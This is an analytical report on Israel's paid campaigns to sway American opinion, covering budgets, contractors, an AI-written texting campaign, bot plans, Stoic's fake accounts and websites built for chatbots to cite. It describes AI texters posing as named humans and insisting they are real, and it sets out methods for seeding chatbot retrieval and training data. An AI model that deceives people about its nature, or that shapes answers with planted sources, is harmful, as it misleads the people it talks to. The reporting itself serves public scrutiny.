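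## Why is Israel buying this work, and how does the money reach US firms?

Israel is paying to reach conservative Americans because it is losing their support, and most Democrats have already turned against it. In late 2025 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told evangelical leaders in Florida that Israel was fighting on an "eighth front" for hearts and minds, especially among young Westerners and American conservatives. In a June 2025 procurement document quoted by the Quincy Institute, the Foreign Ministry had already called it "vital" for the "America First and MAGA" movement to take a pro-Israel stance.

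American money and weapons are at stake. By the institute's count, the United States has spent more than $21 billion in support of Israel's campaign in Gaza. A November 2025 YouGov poll, run with the pro-Palestinian Institute for Middle East Understanding Policy Project, found that a plurality of Republicans opposed extending an agreement that gives Israel American-funded weapons. Polls without such a sponsor also show support falling.

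### How far support has fallen

Gallup regularly asks Americans whether they sympathise more with the Israelis or the Palestinians. The Israelis led by 54% to 31% in 2023, according to AP's *A new Gallup poll shows how Americans' sympathies have shifted*, and still led by 13 points in 2025. In the poll published on 27 February 2026, the Palestinians led by 41% to 36%, which The Jerusalem Post reported was their first lead in the poll. Among people aged 18 to 34, the Palestinians led by 53% to 23%. Democrats account for most of the change, but Republicans' sympathy for the Israelis has also fallen by ten points since 2024, to its lowest level since 2004.

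In the Pew Research Center's spring 2026 survey, run during the war with Iran, 60% of Americans had an unfavourable view of Israel and 37% a favourable one. Jewish Insider's *Israel at new low in favorability* (2026) put the drop since the previous survey at seven points. Republicans were still favourable on balance, by 58% to 41%. But Pew found that 57% of Republicans under 50 had an unfavourable view, up from 50% a year earlier, while large majorities of older Republicans still viewed Israel positively.

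Comparing figures from different pollsters can exaggerate the fall in Israel's popularity on the right. In February 2025 Gallup found that 83% of Republicans viewed Israel favourably, 25 points above Pew's figure for 2026. But Pew's figure includes independents who lean towards the party, and the two organisations run their surveys differently, so the gap does not measure how far Republican support fell in a year.

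Younger evangelical Christians are also less likely than older ones to support Israel. In a Marquette University survey of December 2025, 70% of evangelicals over 60 supported Israel, against 39% of those aged 18 to 29. That gap alone doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, but the Quincy Institute reports that evangelical support fell over several years of Pew polls.

Americans view Israel's government less favourably than its people. In a May 2026 Pew survey, 52% had a favourable view of the Israeli people and 42% an unfavourable one, according to JTA's *Americans' views of Israelis have grown more negative, survey finds* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Israel spends millions to influence US opinion, WSJ reports* put the unfavourable share for the government at 69%. Baptist News Global's *Americans view people of Israel and Palestine more favorably than their governments* reported that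 Republicans under 30 viewed Israelis and Palestinians about equally.

In a July 2025 poll for Israel's Foreign Ministry, 66% of Americans thought Israel had killed mostly civilians in Gaza. Stagwell conducted the poll while its subsidiaries were selling Israel services meant to improve American opinion of it.

### Bad publicity or bad policy?

Israel's leaders mostly blame poor communication for the country's loss of support. Their remedy is *hasbara*, Hebrew for "explanation" and the usual name for Israel's public diplomacy. Ynet reported that Netanyahu told the American programme *60 Minutes* in May 2026 that the loss "correlates almost 100%" with the rise of social media. Gideon Sa'ar, the foreign minister, joined the government in September 2024 in exchange for more hasbara money.

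Some prominent Americans agree with them. Charlie Kirk, the late conservative activist, wrote to Netanyahu in May 2025 that Israel was "losing the information war", according to JTA's *Inside Israel's 'Esther Project'*. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel targets X users, right-wing media with $2 million ad push* quotes Mark Penn, Stagwell's chief executive, as saying that young people "don't know the basics" about Israel. Brad Parscale of Clock Tower X calls misinformation the "existential threat" to the country. Penn's and Parscale's companies earn money from Israel's contracts, so both men have a financial interest in promoting this view.

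Israel's handling of publicity after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 gives some support to this view. Government departments contradicted one another, the public diplomacy minister resigned, and the national hasbara unit had no head. The Foreign Ministry briefly closed its publications in Spanish, Russian and Persian for lack of money.

Other Israelis think better publicity cannot make up for the government's policies. Yaakov Katz of the Jewish People Policy Institute blamed the international outrage on the lack of a coherent plan for Gaza. Dahlia Scheindlin, a columnist at the newspaper Haaretz, has described Israelis' trust in messaging as close to religious faith. The journalist Anshel Pfeffer argues that hasbara keeps Israel looking for excuses when it should be asking what it is getting wrong. Stephen Walt, an American scholar and long-standing critic of the Israel lobby, told the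 Quincy Institute that more spin could backfire because people come to expect it.

The timing of the decline favours the critics. Social media was already widespread in 2022, when 53% of Democrats viewed Israel unfavourably. That share reached 80% by 2026, after wars in Gaza, Lebanon and Iran. Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of Israelis have grown increasingly negative* (2026) also found that views of the Palestinians had hardly changed since 2022. If Palestinian publicity had won Americans over, those views would probably have improved. Netanyahu could reply that social media determines which pictures of a war people see. Polls can't settle that, since most Americans know these wars only through what they read and watch.

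Penn's claim is narrower and easier to test. He thinks Israel can win back much of the "15% that's confused or misinformed", particularly young people without settled views. That could be true even if policy explains most of the decline, and a persuasion pilot with polling is a sensible way to find out.

Israeli officials also need better measurements. Avi Cohen-Scali, who runs the ministry responsible for combating antisemitism, said that an earlier hasbara programme had failed by "every conceivable parameter". He has admitted that he is unsure how to measure success and relies on counting impressions. Starboard's cost per converted voice would give officials like him a better measure, if the firm can calculate it properly.

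Eran Shayovitch, the Foreign Ministry official who leads the hasbara expansion and deals with Piro, wrote in December 2025 that "quite a few successful pilots" had led to a 30% budget increase. In the same post, he acknowledged that nine months was too short to change public opinion fundamentally.

### Budgets, contracts and payments

Published totals for this work range from $50 million to more than $1 billion, mainly because they measure different things. The largest are worldwide hasbara budgets, which pay for American contractors but also for Persian-language spokespeople, Eurovision advertising and visits to Israel. In 2025 the Foreign Ministry sponsored 300 delegations from 70 countries.

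In late 2024 Israel allocated 545 million shekels, about $150 million, to public diplomacy (hasbara) for 2025. JTA describes this as about 20 times the size of earlier hasbara budgets. Haaretz reported a further 150 million shekels in September 2025, a 28% increase. This is probably the increase Shayovitch had in mind, and it would also explain why the Quincy Institute puts the 2025 total at more than $190 million.

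For 2026, Sa'ar and the finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, proposed 2.35 billion shekels. The institute converts this to $750 million and The Jerusalem Post to $730 million, presumably at different exchange rates. The sum is 4.3 times the original budget of 545 million shekels, but almost five times as large in dollars because the shekel had strengthened. The institute calls it a proposal, while the newspaper reports that the government allocated it, so it is unclear whether the ministers got the full amount.

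The institute's total of more than $1 billion since October 2023 depends on that budget, with the figures for 2025 and 2026 making up about $940 million. Much of 2026 was still to come when the institute published its paper in July, so the total is better understood as money set aside than as money spent.

FARA filings show a much smaller figure for the United States. The institute counts more than $100 million since 2023, but that total is for "Israeli clients", a broader category than the government's publicity work. It appears to include the Jewish Agency and the World Zionist Organization, which have their own long-standing programmes, and NSO Group, a private spyware company that spent $7.1 million on lobbying from 2023 to 2025.

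The $100 million also follows years of similar spending. Registered Israeli agents spent $185 million from 2016 to 2023, or about $23 million a year, according to OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics. More than $100 million over the three and a half years to mid-2026 comes to at least $29 million a year. Most of the growth is recent. The institute expects spending in 2026 to be more than three times that of 2024.

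Three other figures are easy to misread:

- feralamerica describes a "roughly $145 million campaign to shape American opinion", but this appears to be the worldwide 545 million shekels converted to dollars.
- Havas has received more than $100 million from Israel since 2018, by Haaretz's count. This is a different $100 million from the FARA total, and includes years of tourism promotion.
- The Wall Street Journal reported at least $50 million in payments to American firms, according to The Jerusalem Post. The newspaper also writes that Parscale "was paid" over $45 million, although Ynet gives that as the value of the contract. The $50 million may therefore include money that Israel had promised but not yet paid.

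### How Israel compares with Qatar and other countries

Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have each spent more than Israel under FARA over the past ten years. But a mid-year forecast by the Quincy Institute has Israel as the largest spender in 2026. Full figures will not be available until firms file their statements in 2027.

The countries are also buying different things. Ynet reports that other former Trump advisers who have worked for Saudi Arabia, India or Qatar typically charged tens of thousands of dollars a month. Clock Tower X's contract started at $1.5 million a month. Lobbyists mainly sell their time and access to officials, whereas much of Clock Tower X's money goes on advertising and text messages to the public, so higher spending doesn't necessarily mean more influence over policy. The institute found that Qatar's lobbyists were the best of any country's at getting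 in-person meetings with officials.

FARA totals also leave out AIPAC, the best-known pro-Israel lobby group. AIPAC does not register, saying that Americans fund it and that it takes no direction from any foreign government. It gave $23 million to the opponents of two members of Congress, Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush. Comparing all spending on behalf of Israel and Qatar would give quite different results from comparing only spending through registered agents.

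### From LaPam through Havas

Most of the large American contracts run from LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency, through Havas. Responsible Statecraft counted seven American subcontractors that had registered in about a year.

Targeted Communications, a Stagwell company with close ties to Republican campaigns, reported receiving $9,892,335.58 and spending $3,584,196.40 in its *Supplemental Statement* for the six months to 31 March 2026. It bought nearly $2 million of advertisements on X, $40,000 on the conservative site Breitbart and $7,500 on The Daily Caller. It also offered guests and stories to news channels, contacting Fox News 48 times and CNN 22 times.

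The firm names its client as Israel's Ministry of Tourism, through LaPam and Havas's American company. This is surprising, because the work was largely political advertising and television bookings. Havas began by promoting tourism for Israel, so the ministry's name may be left over from an older arrangement. The ministry named on a form is not always the body that wanted the work.

Clock Tower X's contract has grown the most. It was originally $6 million, and the Quincy Institute now puts it at $46.5 million over a year. Part of the increase is for digital ads, which a work order scheduled at $4.5 million a month, according to EconoTimes' *DOJ Lists Foreign-Agent Forms for Workers Drop Site Links to Rogers* (2026). Nine months at that rate plus the original $6 million would come to exactly $46.5 million, though this may be a coincidence.

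Clock Tower X is partly an intermediary. The Intercept reported in *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* that by the time the firm had received just over $15 million, it had passed $13 million to other companies. About $6 million went to SparkFire for text messages. Almost $5 million went to Portman Road Strategies, the firm of the Republican strategist Mike Shields, for advertising, consulting and polling. Shields also runs Convergence Media, which employs 14 of the 18 people on Parscale's team. A subsidiary of Salem Media, the conservative broadcaster where Parscale is an executive, received more than $500,000 for advertisements. Parscale and Salem have said they do not pay hosts to say anything specific about Israel.

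### Paying influencers

Havas also pays for influencers through Bridges Partners, a firm owned by two Israeli consultants, Uri Steinberg and Yair Levi, who set it up in Delaware in June 2025. Its campaign is called the Esther Project. The contract allows up to $900,000, but Bridges had received about $200,000 when JTA examined its filings.

Under the price list, Bridges was to receive $60,000 at the start for recruitment and planning, and $140,000 as the first five or six influencers began to post. After that it could receive up to $250,000 a month, followed by $50,000 for a final report. Each influencer was to publish about 25 to 30 items a month on Instagram, TikTok and other platforms. An influencer's earnings per post can't be calculated because the monthly sums also cover production and agency costs.

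The influencers' names are not public. The Quincy Institute and Public Citizen, an American consumer-advocacy group, complained to the Justice Department that none of the influencers had registered.

Israel can reach influencers more cheaply by inviting them to visit. In 2025 the Foreign Ministry gave Israel365, an advocacy organisation, a contract to bring 16 conservative influencers under 30 to the country. The Quincy Institute gives the price as $93,000 and JTA as $86,000, so each guest cost less than $6,000. A conservative influencer who knew about such trips told the institute that Israel usually covers flights and accommodation but pays no fee, which allows guests to say truthfully that Israel does not pay them. Another lost 15,000 Instagram followers after posting about a trip.

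### From LDRS to Starboard and Bimot

LDRS paid for at least two American projects in the autumn of 2026, Starboard's pilot and Bimot Digital's filmed debates. Kurunç's account of the debates draws on Bimot's registration papers of 20 November and on reporting by The Lever, an investigative news site. Bimot is to choose four to six English-speaking debaters and train them intensively in argument and on-camera performance. The debaters then spend ten days visiting American campuses, public spaces and events, where they approach people at random and ask them to talk about Israel. The conversations are voluntary and unscripted, and Bimot films only people who consent. Bimot then has up to 12 weeks to promote the clips with paid advertising.

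If Bimot meets its targets, its $250,000 budget comes to $3,125 for each of 80 videos, or $25 per thousand impressions. Little of the budget seems to go to the debaters. One registered participant, the Israeli activist Havtam Layo, disclosed a fee of $3,139.

The agreement names LDRS, "not the Ministry," as the paying party. This has an ordinary commercial use, since it establishes whom Bimot can pursue if a payment doesn't arrive. Many of the dozens of consultants and commentators Israel hired after October 2023 went unpaid and are now suing. The clause may also be meant to distance the ministry from the videos. Either way, LDRS could still be spending government money, and Bimot's own filing describes LDRS as acting on behalf of the State of Israel.

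The Havas and LDRS routes overlap, because Stagwell has subsidiaries on both. Sludge reported that Stagwell itself oversaw SKDK's work for Havas. Davis Media may also link the two routes. Its exhibit names LDRS as the go-between, but the Quincy Institute writes that the firm's work ran through Havas. LDRS may have been working under Havas at the time, or the institute may have grouped the contract with the others by mistake.

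The table compares what each contract allowed with what the firm is known to have received. Some of the payment figures are months old, so the firms may have received more since.

| Firm | Intermediary | Contract value | Known payments | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock Tower X | Havas | $6 million at first, later $46.5 million | More than $15 million | The Intercept; Quincy Institute |
| Targeted Communications | Havas | Total unclear | $9.9 million in six months | *Supplemental Statement* |
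| Bridges Partners | Havas | Up to $900,000 | Nearly $200,000 | JTA |
| Piro | Havas | $900,000 for its first project | Not reported | The Jerusalem Post |
| SKDK | Havas | $600,000 | $150,000 | Responsible Statecraft |
| Davis Media | LDRS, possibly under Havas | Monthly fee and commission | $161,500 | Quincy Institute |
| Starboard | LDRS | $500,000 | Not reported | Shaw |
| Bimot Digital | LDRS | $250,000 | $151,411 | Kurunç |

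SKDK received a quarter of its contract's value because it left early. Starboard's $500,000 is also only the contracted amount, and Starboard's first six-monthly statement should disclose how much LDRS actually paid.

### Why Israel uses intermediaries

Israel has a commercial reason to use a middleman. A Havas employee told the Quincy Institute anonymously that Israel needed one with a large network of creative agencies and media contacts. LaPam can place an order with one company, which then finds specialists in evangelical outreach, conservative media or TikTok videos and can replace any firm that leaves. LDRS may play the same role on a smaller scale. It specialises in influencers, so it is well suited to managing Bimot's videos, but less obviously suited to managing a campaign with a database of conservatives.

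Reputation probably matters as well, because working for Israel has become risky for some firms. A day after Sludge reported the planned bot programme, SKDK announced it was ending its contract. The Havas employee thought the company's German division did much of the Israeli work because Germans are more sympathetic to Israel than people in many other countries.

An intermediary can also hide the client from those who do business with an American firm. The Daily Caller sold advertising space for Israel's campaign without realising it. Its spokesperson told Responsible Statecraft that the buyer appeared as "LAPAM", a name its sales representative did not recognise. Anyone who looked up Targeted Communications in the Justice Department's database could have found the connection, but a sales representative is unlikely to check for a $7,500 order.

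Israel was concerned about registration by 2018, when a legal memo, later leaked to The Guardian, warned that registering would damage the reputation of American groups that took Israeli money and direction. Another leaked passage said that donors did not want to give to registered groups. Commercial contractors don't depend on donations, which may be one reason Israel now relies on them more. They also let the government choose the audience and control the message, which it cannot openly do with an independent group such as AIPAC.

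Israel doesn't always use a middleman. Sniper Advertising reported an oral agreement with the foreign minister, and its filing lists Sa'ar by name, according to feralamerica. So Israel can hire American firms directly, and it chose to use LDRS for Starboard.

That choice could matter if Israel's government changes. In early December Clash Report, the site Kurunç edits, reported that former army chief Gadi Eisenkot had said he had formed a government. There is no evidence so far that this has affected any of the contracts. Starboard's agreement is with a private company and should expire in February, so a new foreign minister would have little time or reason to stop it. An oral agreement with Sa'ar may be easier to abandon. The next hasbara budget is at even greater risk, because Sa'ar secured the original increase through a coalition deal with Netanyahu, which would not bind another government.

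## How have related contractors used AI and automation to send messages?

The largest known use of AI to send messages for Israel is a texting campaign under Clock Tower X's contract. Since November 2025, Americans have received texts about Israel from senders with names such as John, Emma and Sarah, who claim to belong to "Friends for Peace" or "Partners in Peace". Reporters have found no organisation behind either name.

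Responsible Statecraft's *Mysterious 'peace' groups are sending Americans pro-Israel texts* was the first report on the campaign. One recipient was Jessica, a mother in Alabama who describes her views as America First and is sceptical of the US relationship with Israel. On 7 January, "John" told her that Friends for Peace was gathering views on Israel and asked if she had time to chat. They texted for three days. When Jessica said she got much of her news from X, John warned her about fake accounts posing as civilians in Gaza. He then sent her a video claiming the evidence of bombing and starvation there was fabricated.

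At first, the evidence linking the texts to Clock Tower X was mostly circumstantial. The texts sent people to the firm's YouTube channel, Allies for Peace, and its website, Allyvia, which both carry notices that the firm made them for Israel. In one conversation, the sender acknowledged the firm's support. Stronger evidence came in March, when Clock Tower X (2026) filed a copy of a page from Factsignal, another of its websites, with the name "Friends for Peace" near the copyright notice. A filing in May also showed the firm's payments to SparkFire Technologies, the AI chatbot company. When The Wall Street Journal asked Parscale whether Friends for Peace was a real organisation, he replied, "What do you define as a real organization?"

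Because of the senders' earlier name, the National Collegiate Honors Council received a stream of calls about texts it had nothing to do with. The council runs a partnership with the Nobel Peace Center called "Partners in Peace". The senders switched to "Friends for Peace" in mid-December.

### How the texting works

Recipients' screenshots show the messages they received. Most of what outsiders know about how SparkFire runs the messaging comes from the company's own description of its service, which it calls the "flywheel".

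| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Getting phone numbers | The campaign obtains a list of people to text | The source of the list is unknown; the use of data brokers is an inference |
| Opening question | The sender asks for the person's views on Israel | Documented by recipients |
| Replying | AI reads the answer and writes or chooses the next message | The use of AI is documented; the exact method is inferred |
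| Sending links | The sender offers a Clock Tower X video or website | Documented by recipients |
| Keeping a log | SparkFire stores and analyses the conversation, then uses it to target later messages | Part of SparkFire's standard service; its use in this campaign is likely but unconfirmed |

The Wall Street Journal reported that people who asked how the campaign had got their phone numbers were told the numbers came from publicly available sources. That could mean voter files, some of which include phone numbers. Megan Iorio, the privacy lawyer who criticised the plan to track churchgoers, suggested that the campaign might be buying lists from data brokers.

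It is also unclear how the campaign chose its targets. Responsible Statecraft collected dozens of messages, some in Spanish, sent from four numbers to people in states including California, Florida, Texas and Wisconsin. Many, but not all, of the recipients were sceptical of Israel. The campaign may have selected sceptics, or sceptics may be more likely to complain to a journalist.

The replies could come from simple software that picks whichever question or argument, from a list a person wrote in advance, best fits the recipient's last message. They could also come from a more flexible system, in which a language model writes each reply, following instructions about what to argue and which links to offer. Iorio thought some conversations looked like the simple kind, because the sender summarised what the person had said and then added what seemed to be a stock question or comment. But a language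 model told to acknowledge each answer before moving on could produce the same pattern.

Beth Surdut, a Jewish artist, received a text in June from a sender who kept rephrasing what she said and sending it back to her, according to Ynetnews's summary of the Journal's investigation. When she said she didn't think she was talking to a real person, the sender tried to convince her that she was.

That assurance could occasionally be true. A SparkFire spokesperson said that human team members are "involved throughout the conversation process" and deal directly with recipients. They might, for example, approve the AI's drafts or take over difficult conversations. It is therefore fair to call the texts AI-generated, though software may not have written every message unsupervised.

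The log of these conversations may be as useful to Israel as the texts themselves. Parscale described one aim of his work as finding out what worries people most about Israel, answering those concerns and "reporting the responses to the Israeli government". His contract also requires monthly sentiment analysis and an updated breakdown of the audience into groups, which the conversations could supply. It is unclear whether Israel receives only summaries or also individuals' messages, some of which are personal. Chantel, a Christian who exchanged texts with "Matt", told him how her father's experience as a veteran had shaped her views.

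The messages' subjects have changed with the news. Early conversations were often about Gaza, while a later opening question was about how peace talks with Iran would affect global security. In July Vice President JD Vance accused Israel's influence campaign of trying to undermine American negotiations with Iran. The published texts are weak evidence for that, because the question about the talks is neutral. However, the Quincy Institute found that senders also promoted an April video arguing that the decision to attack Iran "wasn't about Israel".

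According to Raw Story's *Dem congressional candidate files bombshell election interference complaint with state AG*, a candidate named Newkirk complained that the texts were reaching voters in the district where he was challenging Representative Greg Stanton. People in many states received the texts, so their arrival in one district does not show that the campaign was trying to influence that race. However, SparkFire does work in American elections for other clients. Jefferson Rising (2026), a political committee, reported paying the company $110,335 on 31 July.

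### How many texts, and at what cost?

No published account gives an exact number of texts or recipients. Ynetnews reports that the campaign sent millions of messages, whereas Calcalist's *Israel's new influence campaign brings AI into the battle for American opinion* reports that millions of Americans received them. WBUR's *Israel is trying to sway American sentiments through AI-written text messages* (2026), which introduces an interview with Maggie Severns, one of the Journal's reporters on the story, also refers to millions of Americans' phones. Both claims may be right, but "millions of messages" is safer because one conversation can include dozens of texts.

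SparkFire had received $6.5 million by mid-May, according to the Journal. This is probably the same money as the roughly $6 million reported from Clock Tower X's filing, since the U.S. Department of Justice lists a six-monthly statement from the firm on 18 May. The texts continued after that, so the total is probably higher now.

The "$45 million" in some headlines is roughly the value of Parscale's whole contract, not just the texts. By mid-May, payments to SparkFire came to about 14% of that value, but more than 40% of the roughly $15 million that Clock Tower X had received.

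The Quincy Institute gives the same figure, about $45 million, for a campaign that Israel ran on Google, Meta and X from June 2025, with ads that denied there was starvation in Gaza. That campaign was separate from Parscale's contract and began before Israel hired him.

"Millions" of texts is too vague a figure for calculating the cost per message. If the total cost was $6.5 million, each text cost $3.25 if there were 2 million and 65 cents if there were 10 million. The cost per conversation would be more informative, because most people ignore such texts.

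Results from Vector Political, which sells AI texting to campaigns, give a rough idea of how many people answer. The company's Marty Santalucia says in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that about 5–10% of people respond, and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He says the company had sent 2.5 million messages and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred messages. If SparkFire sent 10 million messages and got conversations at the same rate, it would have had 80,000 to 120,000, costing $54 to $81 each.

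SparkFire advertises a 45% "conversion rate". Responsible Statecraft's *Trump pal funneled millions of Israeli gov't cash into US media* presents this as suggesting that the AI persuaded almost half of the recipients. But the conversions may be only clicks or sign-ups, and the rate may cover only people who replied. If 5–10% of people reply and 45% of those convert, the campaign converts about 2–5% of everyone it texts. The 45% figure is also SparkFire's own, and there is no sign that it comes from the Israeli campaign.

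### SKDK's planned bots

In an April 2025 contract, SKDK agreed to use a different kind of automation, a "bot-based program" on Instagram, TikTok, LinkedIn, YouTube and other platforms. The program was part of a strategy to "flood the zone" with the Israeli Foreign Ministry's messages, and its main purpose was to make selected posts more visible. Bots can do this by liking, sharing or commenting on a post, which can lead a platform's recommendation system to show it to more people. Simple software can like and share posts, so the plan did not necessarily involve AI.

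The bots were only one part of a $600,000 contract that was due to run until March 2026. Sludge reports that SKDK was also to coach Israeli spokespeople for television, test how effective influencers were, and pitch stories to journalists at outlets including the BBC, CNN and Fox. We therefore can't tell from the contract price how much Israel was willing to pay for bots.

SKDK later denied having done the bot work, and there is no public evidence that it did. The firm left the project the day after Sludge's first report. A spokesperson told Politico only that the project "had run its course" and would not explain why the firm had stopped (Misbar, 2025). That is an odd description of a contract with more than six months left, and the timing suggests that the publicity contributed to the firm's exit.

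SKDK received $150,000, which would cover three months of work if the fee was spread evenly over the year. The firm had the contract for about four and a half months, so the payment is consistent with ordinary public-relations work for part of that time. The payment doesn't rule out an early trial of the bots, but it doesn't support headlines that described SKDK as running a bot army.

Sludge compared the plan to AI-powered "superbots" that quickly answered pro-Palestinian posts with pro-Israel replies, which Al Jazeera investigated in May 2024. The investigation shows that the technique was in use before SKDK signed, but it is not evidence that SKDK or the Foreign Ministry operated those accounts.

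### Stoic's fake accounts

The evidence is much better for an operation that researchers and technology companies exposed in 2024. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, used fake accounts and websites to spread pro-Israel messages. The Week's *Israel targets US in secret influence campaign* says the main targets were Black Democratic lawmakers and young progressives. Starboard and Clock Tower X, by contrast, have ties mostly to the American right.

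OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found that Stoic had used its tools to write articles and comments, which the fake accounts then posted. OpenAI and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, both removed accounts they had traced to the firm. AI saved Stoic the work of writing, but the operation had trouble getting real people to read the posts. According to Michigan Public's *How Israel tried to use AI to covertly sway Americans about Gaza*, an NPR report, Meta said it had deleted the accounts before they gained traction. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found that the fake accounts in a related network mostly interacted with one another.

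FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks misinformation, linked five websites to Stoic. One rated American universities as "safe" or "unsafe" for Jewish students, another argued against a Palestinian state, and a third dealt with the slave trade in East Africa, where some of the slavers were Muslims. The sites shared an internet address, and their code contained part of Stoic's domain name and pointed to a programmer's account whose name resembled a Stoic co-founder's. Together with OpenAI's and Meta's findings, this evidence makes a strong case that Stoic ran the operation.

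The New York Times, in an article excerpted in AllSides' *Israel Secretly Targets U.S. Lawmakers With Influence Campaign on Gaza War* (2024), reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had allocated about $2 million for the campaign and hired Stoic. The Times relied on documents and four Israeli officials. The minister, Amichai Chikli, denied the reports and accused FakeReporter of slandering Israel and its soldiers. Stoic did not respond to NPR. The documents and officials' accounts are stronger evidence than Chikli's general denial, but the technical evidence links the campaign only to Stoic.

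Undisclosed messaging of this kind predates the language models that can now do much of the writing. In 2009 an Israeli Foreign Ministry official described a plan to pay people to write social-media posts in English and other languages. They would not have to reveal that they worked for the government.

### Covert accounts and registered contractors

Stoic worked in secret, and its link to a ministry emerged only through leaked documents and an examination of website code. Clock Tower X and SKDK registered under FARA, and SKDK's filing made its bot plan public.

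But even when a contractor has registered, the people who receive its messages may not be able to tell who is behind them. If SKDK's bots had run, Instagram users would have seen what looked like ordinary accounts, even though the plan was in a public database. Someone who knows the name Clock Tower X can find the Israeli contract in minutes, but someone who gets a text from "Emma from Friends for Peace" has no real person or organisation to look up. Whether the law requires a label in each text is a separate question. Many recipients learned who was behind the messages only by following a link and finding the notice there, or by asking the sender.

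The texts are also harder to ignore than Stoic's posts, which came from fake accounts that had to attract an audience and mostly failed to. The texts go straight to people's phones, and even sceptics such as Jessica sometimes answered.

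## How do related contractors try to shape chatbot answers, and does it work?

Two American contractors working for Israel publish websites that chatbots can find and quote. Clock Tower X began its network in the autumn of 2025, and Piro launched the Hanover Institute in August 2026. The method works to some extent, because Perplexity, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT have cited pages from one project or the other. But published tests have not shown that the pages changed a chatbot's conclusions about Israel, or that any language model learned from them in training.

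### Training and retrieval

A language model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Programs called crawlers visit websites and save copies of their pages. Common Crawl, the public archive, releases about two billion items a month, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by DFRLab, a research unit of the Atlantic Council. Developers discard duplicates and low-quality pages, then train the model to predict the remaining text. A few websites normally have little influence on the model, because it also learns about Israel from a vast number of other pages. A page can affect only models whose developers collect their data after it appears, and because training is slow, the public may wait many months for one.

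Retrieval is much faster than training. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question. The software turns the question into one or more searches, selects some of the pages it finds, and passes their text to the model, which writes an answer and usually lists its sources. A new page can therefore appear in answers within days. It also has far fewer competitors than in training, because it competes only with other pages on the same question. A page on how military cooperation with Israel benefits American industry has a better chance of being selected than one about starvation in Gaza, which competes with United Nations reports and years of news coverage.

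DFRLab points out that an AI company can block a website from its chatbot's searches at any time, but may have to retrain a model at great expense to remove something the model has learned. Filtering the website out before training is cheaper, but the developer has to know about the site first.

Generative engine optimisation means writing and arranging pages so that chatbots will find and cite them. *Israel's flailing chatbot army* (Porath, 2026) explains that it adapts the older practice of search engine optimisation, which tries to move a page up Google's results. Critics often call the Israeli work "LLM poisoning", where LLM stands for large language model. That term suits training better than retrieval, because reading a page to answer a question does not change the model. Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* likewise distinguishes publishing material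 for chatbots to find from retraining or modifying them.

### Clock Tower X's websites

Clock Tower X's contract calls for websites and other content to produce "GPT framing results on GPT conversations". This is not a standard technical term, but it presumably means getting chatbots to describe Israel the way the client prefers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, the firm must also run monthly search engine optimisation campaigns and is judged by "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches.

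The firm gave each website its own name and subject. The Quincy Institute describes eleven:

| Website | Subject |
|---|---|
| Paxpoint.org | Israel's peace agreements and humanitarian projects |
| Allyvia.org | How Americans benefit from the alliance with Israel |
| Factsignal.org | Hamas's designation as a terrorist group |
| Cognitura.org | How extremist groups operate |
| Justorium.org | The legality of Israel's military action in Gaza |
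| Culturavia.org | Cultural ties between the two countries |
| Compassionpulse.org | Israel's protection of civilians and delivery of aid |
| Innovascope.org | Technology partnerships |
| Econora.org | Trade |
| Feedingyoufiction.com | Claims that footage from Gaza is staged |
| Thetruthaboutiran.com | The case for the war against Iran |

Published counts of the sites differ. The Washington Examiner also found eleven in March 2026, but Axios reported nine a month later, so the network's growth can't explain the difference. Nine of the eleven have addresses ending in ".org". The other two are a collection of videos and a site about one war, and Parscale's team may not have counted them as part of the AI project. The Guardian's figure of seven covers only the sites that appeared in Common Crawl's July index.

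Clock Tower X designed the content using Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests. Axios reports that the team built an imitation AI platform and tested whether it drew on the sites. Pages did best when they had solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure. The team can use such tests to compare drafts cheaply, but the results are reliable only if the imitation selects pages as real chatbots do. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini may select pages differently, and their makers can change how they do so without telling anyone.

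The sites follow the recipe closely, at least in layout. Econora's *The Business Case for Israel* (2026) has a numbered table of contents, a list of key takeaways and two footnotes, but both footnotes lead to articles about the same book by a rabbi, Leo Dee. On the day it filed that page with the Justice Department, Clock Tower X also filed a Fact Signal article that refers readers to "a recent investigation" of who funds reporting on Israel and links to Cognitura, another of the company's sites. Such links help crawlers find pages, and they can make it look as though several organisations support a claim.

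Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) found that most of the sites average only a few hundred unique visitors a month, although they have published hundreds of posts since October 2025. One post asserts that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organisations. Another casts doubt on accounts of the killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl. The low traffic could mean that the sites are mainly for chatbots, or that Clock Tower X tried to attract human readers and failed. Low traffic also matters less here than for an ordinary website, since someone who reads a chatbot's summary of a page may never open the page.

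Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was using the sites to influence search results and chatbots, and defended this as correcting false claims that originate with Iran. He called it "ethical and critical" to have accurate information in AI systems, and pointed out that his firm had disclosed the work.

### Piro's Hanover Institute

Piro has been less open about its aims. Its co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that the firm's work was to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record and counter misinformation about Israel. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* notes that Piro's agreement with Havas does not mention influencing AI. But the month before, Rosenberg had advertised on LinkedIn that Piro had spent months "reverse-engineering" how ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity put their answers together. The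 firm's website offers clients "content engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility".

The site's technical setup also suggests that it was meant for chatbots to read. Piro built it with Res, an online service that analyses how chatbots find sources and helps companies write material that chatbots will cite. The site also has a file called llms.txt, which 404 Media describes as making a website easier for language models to read and which an ordinary reader would have no use for.

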